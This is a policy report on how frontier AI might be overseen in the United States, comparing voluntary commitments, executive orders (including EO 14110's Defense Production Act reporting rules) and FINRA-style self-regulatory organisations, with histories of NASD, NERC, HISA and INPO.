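# Executive orders, self-regulatory organisations and other institutions for overseeing frontier AI in the United States

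## The institutions under discussion and three questions to ask of each

A frontier model is an AI model at least as capable as the most advanced models of its time. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, and products in health care, finance and education now run on the same few of them. The United States has no statute that creates a regulator for frontier models. Officials, companies and scholars have instead tried or proposed promises by the companies, presidential orders, new uses of old laws, and a private regulator like the one that polices American stockbrokers.

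*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) explains why ordinary product rules might not be enough. A developer may not know what a model can do until after its release, because some abilities appear suddenly as models grow and because users keep finding new ways to draw them out. A determined user can get around safeguards that stop most others. Capabilities also spread between developers. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and about seven months later DeepMind had built a model that did better on a wide range of tests. The dangers the paper describes include a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, or one that can carry out catastrophic cyberattacks. It acknowledges that experts still dispute the nature and scale of these risks. Several employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write it, so the call for regulation did not come only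 from the industry's critics.

### What oversight would have to do

Overseeing frontier AI requires somebody to write the rules, find out what companies are building, test the models, and stop companies that break the rules or punish them afterwards. Finding out what companies are building includes learning about models the public has never seen, since leading developers run systems internally that are more capable than the ones they sell. Testing ideally takes place in a pre-release review, in which government or an outside body tests a model before the developer offers it to customers.

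Different bodies do these jobs at present. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that companies build and decide, outside evaluators examine and warn, and governments regulate within their own borders, but no structure connects the power to build with the power to check or the authority to stop. The government institutes that test AI models are an example. The American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department and tests models by agreement with their developers. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) credits the first such institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, with real technical work, but none of them could impose a sanction or order a company to pause a release.

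It also matters when an institution can use its authority. A fine deters a company that expects to be around to pay it. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that a developer whose model caused a catastrophe could not cover the damages, and so has little reason to weigh them in advance. If the worst harms are irreversible, some checks have to happen before release.

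### Six kinds of institution

The lightest institution is the **voluntary commitment**, a public promise that a company makes, alone or with others, to do something such as test a model for dangerous abilities. The promise covers only the companies that make it and is only weakly enforced, through reputation, contracts and pressure from peers. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that such schemes cannot reach companies that stay out, or people who run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and use beyond the developer's control. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), developers define what safety means, judge whether they have achieved it and revise the commitment when they choose, and once one developer weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. Still, voluntary schemes need no legislation, and regulators often later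 borrow the practices that companies developed under them.

An **executive order** is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can use only powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives. The order binds officials, and the next president can revoke it.

An **existing agency** can apply a statute that Congress passed for some other purpose. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reviewed the powers that might be used this way. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can sue over unfair or deceptive business practices, and it can demand confidential information for an industry study without alleging wrongdoing. The Commerce Department runs export controls, the legal restrictions on sending goods, software or technology abroad or giving foreign nationals access to them. The Defense Production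 Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defence. Each of these powers binds companies, but only within the terms of the statute. The agency can drop the policy, a court can rule that the agency has exceeded its authority, and Congress can change the statute. The institute concluded that officials could not assemble a full licensing system for frontier models from these powers.

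A **new agency with licensing** would need an act of Congress. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it, as with the sale of new drugs. Permits could be required for releasing a model or, more intrusively, for developing one; the United States already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens. Every developer the statute covers would have to comply, and the agency would last until Congress abolished it or a court struck it down. Congress could also create an agency that sets rules and fines violators but grants no permits. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, where other methods look inadequate, and they warn that rules written too early may lock in a poor understanding of the technology.

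A **self-regulatory organisation (SRO)** is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under the supervision of a government agency. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The name can mislead because "self-regulation" more often means voluntary self-regulation. Thomas, who wants an SRO for AI, says an SRO differs in having a statute, compulsory membership and government oversight. Compulsory membership matters most for preventing companies from undercutting one another, since no competitor can gain by staying out. The supervising agency approves the SRO's rules, hears appeals from its decisions and can act in its place, partly because the Constitution limits how much government power Congress may give a private body. Congress can end the arrangement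 by repealing the statute.

A **private standards body** publishes technical rules, for instance on how to test a model, and can rewrite or withdraw them. The rules are binding only if a contract, a law or a regulator makes them so, and whoever adopted a standard can stop requiring it. European product safety law has relied on technical standards since the 1980s, and Thomas notes that the European Union's AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to private bodies in which industry has most of the seats.

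### What a president can order

Only Congress makes statutes. The president carries them out, and can use executive orders to tell officials how. These orders govern officials and agencies and usually affect private individuals only indirectly, according to a 1957 House committee study quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2001), Congress's own research office. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a later guide from the same office, explains that the Constitution does not mention such orders and that no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. Each order therefore has to draw on some power the president already has.

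The leading case arose during the Korean War, when the steel companies and their workers' union failed to agree on a new contract and the union called a national strike for 9 April 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Two statutes, one of them the DPA, allowed the government to seize property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions and complained that the DPA's procedure was too slow for the crisis. It argued instead that the president's combined powers as chief executive and commander in chief were enough to justify the seizure.

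In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court disagreed. The power to issue the order had to come "either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and the majority found it in neither. In 1947 Congress had considered government seizure as a remedy for strikes and rejected it. Truman had made his own policy and told an official to impose it on private companies. That was lawmaking, and the emergency did not give the president Congress's power to make laws.

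Later courts have relied less on the majority's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson. As Richards summarises it, the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. If an order says AI companies must report their test results, and a statute lets the president demand the information, a company has to answer because of the statute. Without such a statute, the order can tell an agency to ask, but the company can decline. Courts allow presidents more latitude in foreign affairs and national security than in domestic matters, and much of the case for overseeing frontier AI is about national security. That latitude has limits, though, since Truman lost his case while fighting a war.

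Even a lawful order is easy to remove. It stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but a successor can cancel it without consulting Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?*, which summarised research for an earlier change of administration, contrasted orders with statutes, which no president can repeal or amend alone. A company deciding how much to spend on complying with an order therefore has to consider the next election.

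### Legal footing, enforcement power and suitability

The institutions can be compared on three questions: what law each one rests on, what it can force a company to do, and whether it suits a technology that changes within months.

Legal footing covers where an institution's authority comes from, how likely a court is to uphold it, and how easily someone could take it away. Voluntary commitments need almost no legal footing, so companies can make or drop them quickly.

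The useful test of enforcement power is what happens when a company refuses to comply. Can anyone make it hand over documents, submit a model for testing, pay a fine, delay a release, or withdraw a model that customers already use? These powers differ greatly in strength, and an institution may be able to demand documents but not the withdrawal of a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and regard the power to call a stop as "a claim, not a fact" unless somebody has used it, or tested it with independent observers present. That standard is demanding for a new institution, but they are right to warn about powers that exist only on paper.

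Suitability is less tidy, and four things go into it.

One question is how quickly an institution can revise its rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Rules can also become outdated in unexpected ways. Some existing rules identify risky models by the amount of computing power used to train them, but developers can now make a model more capable by using more computing power when it answers a question, which a training threshold misses. Leaving the details to an agency only partly helps. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) estimates that setting up a new agency could take years, after which most substantive rules would have to go out for public comment and the significant ones to the White House for review. Some agency procedures are much faster. In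 August 2022 the Commerce Department restricted Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia by sending the company a letter, with immediate effect. Speed therefore depends a good deal on the procedure, not just on whether the institution is public or private.

Technical expertise is harder to acquire. People who work at the companies hold much of the knowledge a regulator would need, and Thomas adds that government pay and hiring rules make them difficult to recruit. Anderljung and colleagues connect the shortage to capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public, because officials who know less than the companies come to depend on them. Yet working closely with the companies also risks capture. According to *Signals in the Noise*, Britain's institute won enough trust to test models before release, which no other independent body had achieved, but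 such closeness reduces the desire for tougher enforcement. Anderljung and colleagues suggest some partial remedies, such as a waiting period before a former official may work for a regulated company.

Another question is whether the institution can get access to secret information held by the companies and the government. The companies have their training methods, internal test results and unreleased models. The government has classified intelligence about who may be trying to steal or misuse those models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack this intelligence. An agency needs a legal power or the companies' goodwill to see their trade secrets, while a private body needs the government's permission to see the intelligence.

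The last question is how well each institution can reach foreign and open-weight models, and every candidate is weak here. American rules affect foreign developers mainly through what the United States controls, such as access to its market and exports of advanced chips. Open-weight models are even harder to control, because once a developer has published the parameters, nobody can recall them, and a user with some skill can remove the safeguards. Export rules offer little help, because they generally exempt software that its maker has published without restriction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so an institution that holds back a dangerous closed model may delay access to its capabilities by only months. Institutions need to act on an open-weight model before its release, and an American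 institution may be unable to do so when the developer is abroad.

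## How supervised self-regulation developed in finance and other industries, 1934 to 2025

The self-regulatory organisation is probably the least familiar of the six kinds of institution to people outside finance. Congress developed it in stages. In 1934 it gave legal duties to existing private bodies and left them mostly alone. Over the following decades, Congress and the SEC took over more of their decisions, usually after the bodies had failed at something.

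### From the exchanges to the Maloney Act

Stock exchanges disciplined their own members long before federal law required it. The New York Stock Exchange was a member-owned club, and in 1930, a year after the market crashed, its president called it "a triumphant example of the possibilities of self-regulation in modern business". The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and made the exchanges its partners in regulation, requiring them to police their members' compliance with federal law as well as with their own rules.

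Congress left this work to the exchanges for a practical reason. John Dickinson, an assistant secretary of commerce, accepted that the exchanges might be less diligent than the government would wish, but he thought direct federal regulation on such a scale would be so ineffective that the risk was worth taking. *The Institution of Experience*, the SEC Historical Society's history of self-regulatory organisations, describes the outcome as a compromise.

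The 1934 act dealt mainly with exchanges, but many brokers traded elsewhere, "over the counter". Their trade association had no power to enforce its standards, and many of its members preferred it that way. The Depression persuaded a few influential members to try something stricter. A New Deal statute of 1933 let industries write legally binding codes of fair competition, and the investment bankers wrote one. The code lost its legal force in 1935, when the Supreme Court held the statute unconstitutional. Officials asked the SEC to enforce the code, but the agency preferred an independent private body and began working with the bankers on a bill to create one.

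In June 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which allowed associations of brokers to register with the SEC, write rules for their members and punish anyone who broke them. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in August 1939 and had 2,616 member firms by the end of the year. The drafters had expected several such associations, perhaps one for each region, according to the SEC Historical Society, but NASD was the only one for 36 years.

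Joining NASD was voluntary, but the act encouraged it by letting members deal with one another at wholesale prices while outsiders had to pay retail. The SEC Historical Society calls this government-sanctioned cartelisation, and the SEC soon had to limit it. In 1942 NASD imposed a minimum capital rule to exclude less reputable firms. The SEC disallowed the rule because Congress had meant the association to be open to the whole industry. In 1945 the SEC decided that NASD had no authority to enforce agreements on minimum prices. Even with the price advantage, about 1,000 of the 5,785 registered broker-dealers were still outside NASD in 1962. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all registered broker-dealers.

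### How authority moved to the SEC

William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when Congress passed the Maloney Act, wanted the industry to lead and the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use", which he hoped nobody would ever have to use. The SEC Historical Society writes that for almost four decades the agency was usually willing to let the private bodies act first.

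During much of that time, unpaid committees of brokers ran NASD's fourteen districts. By 1947 NASD had enough staff to examine a third of its members' main offices each year, which the SEC considered adequate. But a large SEC study in 1963 concluded that NASD relied too heavily on committees and lacked professional management. NASD raised its fees, hired its first paid president in 1964, and had about 400 staff by 1973.

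A bigger failure came in the late 1960s, when share trading grew faster than brokers could process the paperwork, which they still did largely by hand. Many firms collapsed, including members of the New York Stock Exchange, which was responsible for checking that its members were financially sound. Congress investigated for several years and then passed the Securities Acts Amendments of 1975.

The amendments let the SEC initiate changes to a private body's rules as well as approve them, and gave it a larger role in discipline. The private bodies had to put outsiders on their boards. Congress also told the SEC to join the country's separate trading venues into a national market system. According to a 1978 SEC speech, this was new because the agency had until then kept markets honest mainly by prosecuting offenders, and could not compel the industry to adopt a particular technology.

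The next expansion came from a conflict of interest, because NASD supervised the dealers on Nasdaq, an electronic market that it had launched in 1971 and also owned. In 1994 two economists showed that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profits on each trade high. The SEC investigated, censured NASD in 1996 for failing to police the dealers, and got it to promise to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. NASD moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary.

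Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, calls this long shift the federalisation of self-regulation. The private body survives and does most of the daily work, while the agency increasingly determines the rules and reviews the decisions. In Frazier's account, some of the shift was justified because these bodies could fine firms and shut them out of the market, and experience had shown gaps between what they did and what investors needed. The history supports this, but it also suggests that the old arrangement was unstable. The SEC was supposed to stay in the background unless self-regulation failed, but from there it was poorly placed to see a failure coming. It therefore learned of each failure late, and Congress or the agency responded with closer supervision that nobody later relaxed.

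The SEC intervenes less than its formal powers suggest. It may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any SRO it supervises (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*), but it rarely edits them. It can get most of what it wants by asking for changes before it approves a proposal.

### The 2007 merger and FINRA today

By the early 2000s many large brokers answered to both NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, which duplicated each other's work and sometimes had inconsistent rules. The exchange had also become part of a for-profit company, which gave it a reason to be lenient with important customers. On 30 July 2007, with the SEC's approval, NASD absorbed the parts of the exchange's regulatory arm that dealt with member firms, enforcement and arbitration, and the combined body took the name FINRA.

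FINRA began with about 5,000 member firms. By 2025 mergers and closures had reduced the number to 3,184, according to FINRA, although the number of people registered to work for them had hardly changed, at 639,723. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) reports a staff of about 3,700, down from 4,200 a year earlier after voluntary buyouts. Operating revenue was $1.663 billion after $150 million in rebates to members. About 60 per cent came from regulatory fees, most of which rise and fall with the firms' income and trading. The rest came from charges for services such as registration and examinations, and from contract work for other regulators. FINRA receives no tax money, but it must file any new fee with the SEC, which publishes the proposal for comment.

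Fines made up less than 5 per cent of FINRA's operating revenue in 2025. Its annual report puts them at $77.6 million, while its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* gives $74.2 million. Relying on fines would give a regulator an incentive to impose them, so FINRA plans each budget as if it will collect none and restricts how it spends the money (FINRA, 2026). In 2025 it also ordered firms and brokers to pay $17.1 million to customers they had harmed, suspended 235 people and four firms, barred 187 people from the industry, and expelled one firm. FINRA's *Key Statistics* show that expulsions were also rare in earlier years, with one to seven a year from 2020 to 2024.

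The board that approves FINRA's budget and rules has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, by Thomas's count. Public governors may have no material business relationship with a member firm, while industry governors must have a current or recent tie to one. The merger settled NASD's power struggles between large and small firms with a formula under which small firms elect three governors, large firms three and mid-sized firms one. Member firms do not elect the public governors. When FINRA began, its chief executive appointed them after a nominating committee reviewed the candidates, according to the SEC Historical Society.

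Richard Ketchum, then FINRA's chief executive, defended this balance in 2010. He argued that brokers should have substantial representation in a body they have to join, but that most of its board should not have to fear being voted out by the firms it regulates. The arrangement keeps the industry from choosing a majority, but it also keeps the selection of governors within FINRA, since neither the president nor the SEC appoints them.

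### One rule, from first notice to final text

A recent change to the rules on day trading shows how FINRA sets binding rules for its members. The previous rule, which was almost 25 years old, covered customers with margin accounts, who trade partly with money borrowed from their broker. Customers who made four or more day trades (buying and selling the same security on the same day) within five business days generally counted as "pattern day traders" and had to keep at least $25,000 in their accounts. One purpose was to protect people from losing their returns to commissions, which many brokers have since stopped charging. Customers and firms had complained for some time that the rule was onerous.

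In October 2024 FINRA published a notice asking whether its day-trading rule still worked. Ideas for new rules can come from firms, investors, FINRA's staff or the SEC. FINRA's staff then draft the text and estimate its economic effects, and committees of small and large firms review it before the board does. The board approved a new version of the day-trading rule in September 2025 (FINRA, 2025). It dropped the $25,000 minimum and the "pattern day trader" label. Firms would instead have to check that each customer had enough money in the account to match the risk taken during the day. They could do this by blocking risky trades as they happened or by making a single calculation afterwards.

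FINRA filed the proposal on 29 December 2025 with the SEC, the government agency that would decide on it. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2026) records the steps. The agency published the proposal on 14 January, took public comments for three weeks and extended its own deadline for a decision to 14 April. FINRA answered the comments in March and amended the timetable for implementing the rule on 2 April. The SEC approved the amended proposal on the day of the deadline. The rule took effect on 4 June 2026, and FINRA (2026) gave firms that needed longer until October 2027.

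The process took about twenty months, of which the SEC's part took only three and a half. FINRA spent more than a year consulting and drafting before filing, even though it was loosening a rule that many of its members disliked. SEC approval can take longer. FINRA says the SEC generally has up to 240 days from publication to decide. In limited circumstances, a rule can take effect as soon as FINRA files it, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend it. A private body can therefore act quickly under this system only for certain kinds of rule.

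### One disciplinary case, from the interview to the appeals court

FINRA's staff examine firms on a regular cycle and also in response to complaints or suspicious patterns. In March 2015 its investigators questioned Craig Taddonio, the chief executive of the brokerage firm Craig Scott Capital, under oath. Taddonio told them the firm had no recording devices and did not record calls with customers. The evidence against this included receipts for the devices, photographs of them on brokers' desks, and testimony that thousands of audio files had disappeared from the firm's server.

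The underlying misconduct was churning, in which a broker trades heavily in a customer's account to earn commissions. According to the SEC opinion in the case, Edward Beyn, one of the firm's senior brokers, churned the accounts of nine customers. Taddonio received reports full of warning signs but did little about them, and investors lost millions of dollars. BrokeAndBroker's *The Six-Year FINRA and SEC Regulatory Saga of Craig Scott Capital* (2023) recounts that FINRA expelled the firm in 2017. FINRA then pursued the two men.

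A formal case begins when FINRA's enforcement department files a complaint with its Office of Hearing Officers. According to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*, a three-person panel then hears the evidence. A FINRA employee chairs it, and the other two members are usually current or former members of the industry. The losing side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a committee of industry and non-industry members, and FINRA does not enforce the penalty while the appeal is pending. The council can also increase a penalty, as it did with Taddonio's for failing to supervise the firm's brokers. FINRA ultimately barred both men from working for any member firm in any capacity.

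The two men appealed to the SEC in February 2019. The agency reviewed the whole record afresh and upheld the bars in April 2023, more than four years later. A bar normally stays in force during an appeal to the SEC, so the delay kept them out of the industry, as it would have even if FINRA had been wrong.

The case ended on 3 January 2025, almost ten years after the interview, when a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, upheld the SEC's decision in *Beyn v. SEC* (2025). The court asked whether substantial evidence supported the findings and whether the SEC had abused its discretion in approving the penalties, rather than retrying the case. Taddonio complained that the same FINRA lawyer had helped the council judge the case and later argued FINRA's side before the SEC. The court said the SEC's fresh review had cured any such error. It declined to consider Beyn's claim that FINRA's hearings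 are unconstitutional, because he had not raised it with the SEC.

The legality of self-regulation evidently depends a good deal on the SEC's review. Without it, the court would have had to decide whether a private organisation that acted as investigator, prosecutor and judge had treated its own members fairly.

### Why expulsion is so severe

FINRA can deprive a firm of its business by expelling it. Anyone who wants to trade securities for customers must register with the SEC. Under the U.S. Code (2020), that registration does not take effect until the firm has joined a registered securities association, or an exchange if it trades only there, unless the SEC grants an exemption. FINRA is the only association open to brokers in general, so a firm it expels has almost no way to keep trading for customers. A person whom FINRA has barred has almost no way to work in the business, since nearly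 every employer is a member firm that may not hire them.

The threat of expulsion also makes smaller penalties work, because a firm that refuses to pay a fine or hand over its records could lose the right to trade. Courts look closely at expulsion for the same reason. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably cannot lawfully expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC has reviewed the case.

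### Electricity, futures, horse racing and nuclear power

**The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC)** writes the rules that keep the electricity grid stable. Utilities founded it in 1968, after a blackout across the north-east, and for decades its standards were voluntary. In August 2003 a much larger blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had violated those standards. Congress responded in 2005 by making them compulsory. The statute binds every owner, operator and user of the main grid, whether or not it belongs to NERC. NERC relies on fines, which can reach $1 million or more a day, rather than expulsion, because disconnecting a utility would cut off its customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises NERC and must approve each standard. Thomas notes that the commission can order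 NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject but cannot penalise an inadequate response. The commission also cannot write the standard itself, so NERC has more control over its rules than FINRA has over its own.

**The National Futures Association (NFA)** is the organisation most similar to FINRA. It oversees firms that deal in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal agency, registered it in 1981. The NFA's power comes from compulsory membership. Its members may not do futures business with firms that are required to join but have not, so an expelled firm also loses its trading partners. Government approval of rules is lighter than in securities. The NFA can put a new rule into effect ten days after sending it to the commission, unless the commission decides within that time to review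 it.

**The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA)** is the newest supervised self-regulator. Congress created it in 2020, after a series of horse deaths at a California track and a federal doping case against prominent trainers. Until then each state had made its own racing rules. HISA now writes national rules on track safety and drugs, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission. Trainers, jockeys and owners must register with HISA to take part in the races it covers, and it can suspend them. Five of its nine directors must come from outside the industry. At first the commission could only approve or reject HISA's proposals. In December 2022, a few weeks after a federal appeals court found that arrangement unconstitutional, Congress let the commission rewrite the rules as well. This shift of authority took two years, compared with about four decades in securities.

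**The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)** has no legal power. The companies that run American nuclear plants founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Teams that include staff from rival companies inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. The grades are confidential, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The operators also know that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against all of them. These strong incentives to cooperate have not always been enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that licenses the plants, shut the plant down after finding that operators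 had been sleeping on duty. INPO then repeated its criticism, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had more effect once a public agency had shown that it was willing to close a plant.

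## Voluntary commitments and the first executive order on frontier models, 2023 to January 2025

The White House began asking AI developers for voluntary safety commitments in 2023, when the industry had no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to the White House, President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris brought in the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in May. By 21 July, those four companies and three others, Amazon, Inflection and Meta, had agreed to a list of commitments.

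### The eight promises

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) set out eight commitments for AI companies, two of which concerned safety. The companies would have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). These testers would check whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, whether it could hack or copy itself, and whether it was biased. The companies would also share information about such dangers with one another and with governments.

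Two more promises concerned security. The companies would protect the weights, or trained parameters, of unreleased models from thieves and disloyal employees, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four were meant to earn public trust. The companies would help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on the abilities and limits of each significant new model, research harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

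Where the promises mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the text named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among those excluded. A company had therefore promised nothing about how it would test a new model that only matched GPT-4. Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Several of them might never have built a model that led the field, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. Apple signed in July 2024.

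The commitments contained no penalties and no procedure for checking compliance. The Federal Trade Commission might have pursued a company for deception if it advertised a promise while breaking it, but this was unlikely because so many of the promises were vague. The administration described the commitments as a bridge to government action, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

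### How far the companies kept them

In the most thorough check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that the answer was yes. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers. The promises' ambiguous wording caused much of the disagreement.

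The companies scored an average of 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. All 16 companies published something about what their models could do, a commitment that also helps them advertise.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92 per cent. This average is inflated because half of the companies made no models that generate them and mostly received the points anyway. The eight that did averaged 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other promise.

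Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero and none had full marks. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit for sharing non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute (now called CAISI) test their models.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish reports. A company may guard its model weights carefully without describing its defences, since a description could help a thief. Some of the companies barely develop models, so the promise about weights made little sense for them. The method can also be too generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with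 child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's business practices. The study is better evidence of how open the companies were than of how they behaved. Even so, almost a year and a half after the first companies signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what the average company had promised, which is a poor result for a scheme meant to build trust. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as keeping them, and that companies report publicly on what they did, for instance after six months.

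### An executive order with a statute behind it

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and it appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of its 36 pages assigned tasks to federal agencies, such as writing guidelines and assessing risks to power grids and banks. Section 4.2 went further and required private developers to report to the government.

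Unlike Truman's seizure of the steel mills, this requirement relied on a statute, the DPA. Congress passed the act in response to the Korean War and has gradually widened its definition of national defence, which now includes homeland security and domestic emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950, Before Passage of P.L. 113-172*. (A separate part of the act gives competitors relief from antitrust law when they cooperate under a government-approved voluntary agreement.)

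Section 705 of the act lets the president demand information, reports and sworn testimony from any person, and inspect records and property, where this is necessary or appropriate to administer the act. In 2003 Congress added that the power extends to studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. If somebody defies a subpoena, a court can order compliance and punish further refusal as contempt. Wilful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, but the threat of prison could deter its executives. The government must keep the answers confidential if the company asks, unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defence.

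The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start using this power. Developers of what it called dual-use foundation models, large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public health, had to report on three subjects:

- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected those;
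- the results of red-team tests, and any steps taken to make the model safer.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where these were and how powerful they were.

### What the thresholds measured

The order used the amount of arithmetic as a simple test of which models and clusters it covered. Training a model involves a huge number of small calculations that gradually adjust its parameters. An operation is a single step, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a "floating-point" operation is one on numbers stored in the format that computers use for fractions. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. By that rule, a model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

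| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Capacity above 10^20 operations per second, with links faster than 300 gigabits per second |

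The threshold for clusters was a speed, while the thresholds for models were total numbers of operations. A cluster exactly at the threshold would take a million seconds, or nearly twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and longer in real training. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than for other models, presumably because a much smaller model could be dangerous if trained on genetic sequences.

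An operation count is useful to a regulator because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. But it measures the computation that went into a model, and a developer with better methods can get the same abilities from fewer operations. The order partly allowed for this by making its numbers provisional and telling the Commerce Department to update them regularly. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds. Operation counts came up again in 2026 as a possible test of which companies would have to join an AI self-regulator.

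### What the order could not compel

If a company had reported that its new model gave an amateur real help in making a biological weapon, officials could have prepared for the danger, but nothing in section 4.2 let them order the company to change the model, delay its release or withdraw it. The order set no standard that a model had to meet. Until the government had written guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report results only from the tests they had chosen to run on the listed dangers. The duty to report may have encouraged companies to test, since having no results to report would look bad, but they still decided for themselves what to release.

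### The reporting rule and the argument over the DPA

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as building or planning such models. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported the new requirement three days later.

The department did not propose a permanent system until September 2024. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, published the proposed rule in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Every quarter, a company would email the bureau if it had passed a threshold or planned to do so within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer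 any follow-up questions. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds, and that complying with the rule would take them about 5,000 hours of work a year in total. The number of companies was uncertain partly because all or nearly all existing models had needed fewer than 10^26 operations. The rule covered people and organisations in the United States and American companies' foreign branches, but a foreign laboratory with no American presence would not have had to report. The rule made no exception for open-weight models.

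Some Republicans in Congress called this a flawed use of the DPA, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Their view is easy to defend from the statute, which exists to ensure that industry can supply what the country's defence needs. Asking a steel company how much armour plate it can produce fits that purpose, but asking a software company whether its commercial product might help a terrorist looks more like safety regulation, which Congress had not enacted for AI. Quarterly reports with no end date also look more like permanent supervision than an industry study.

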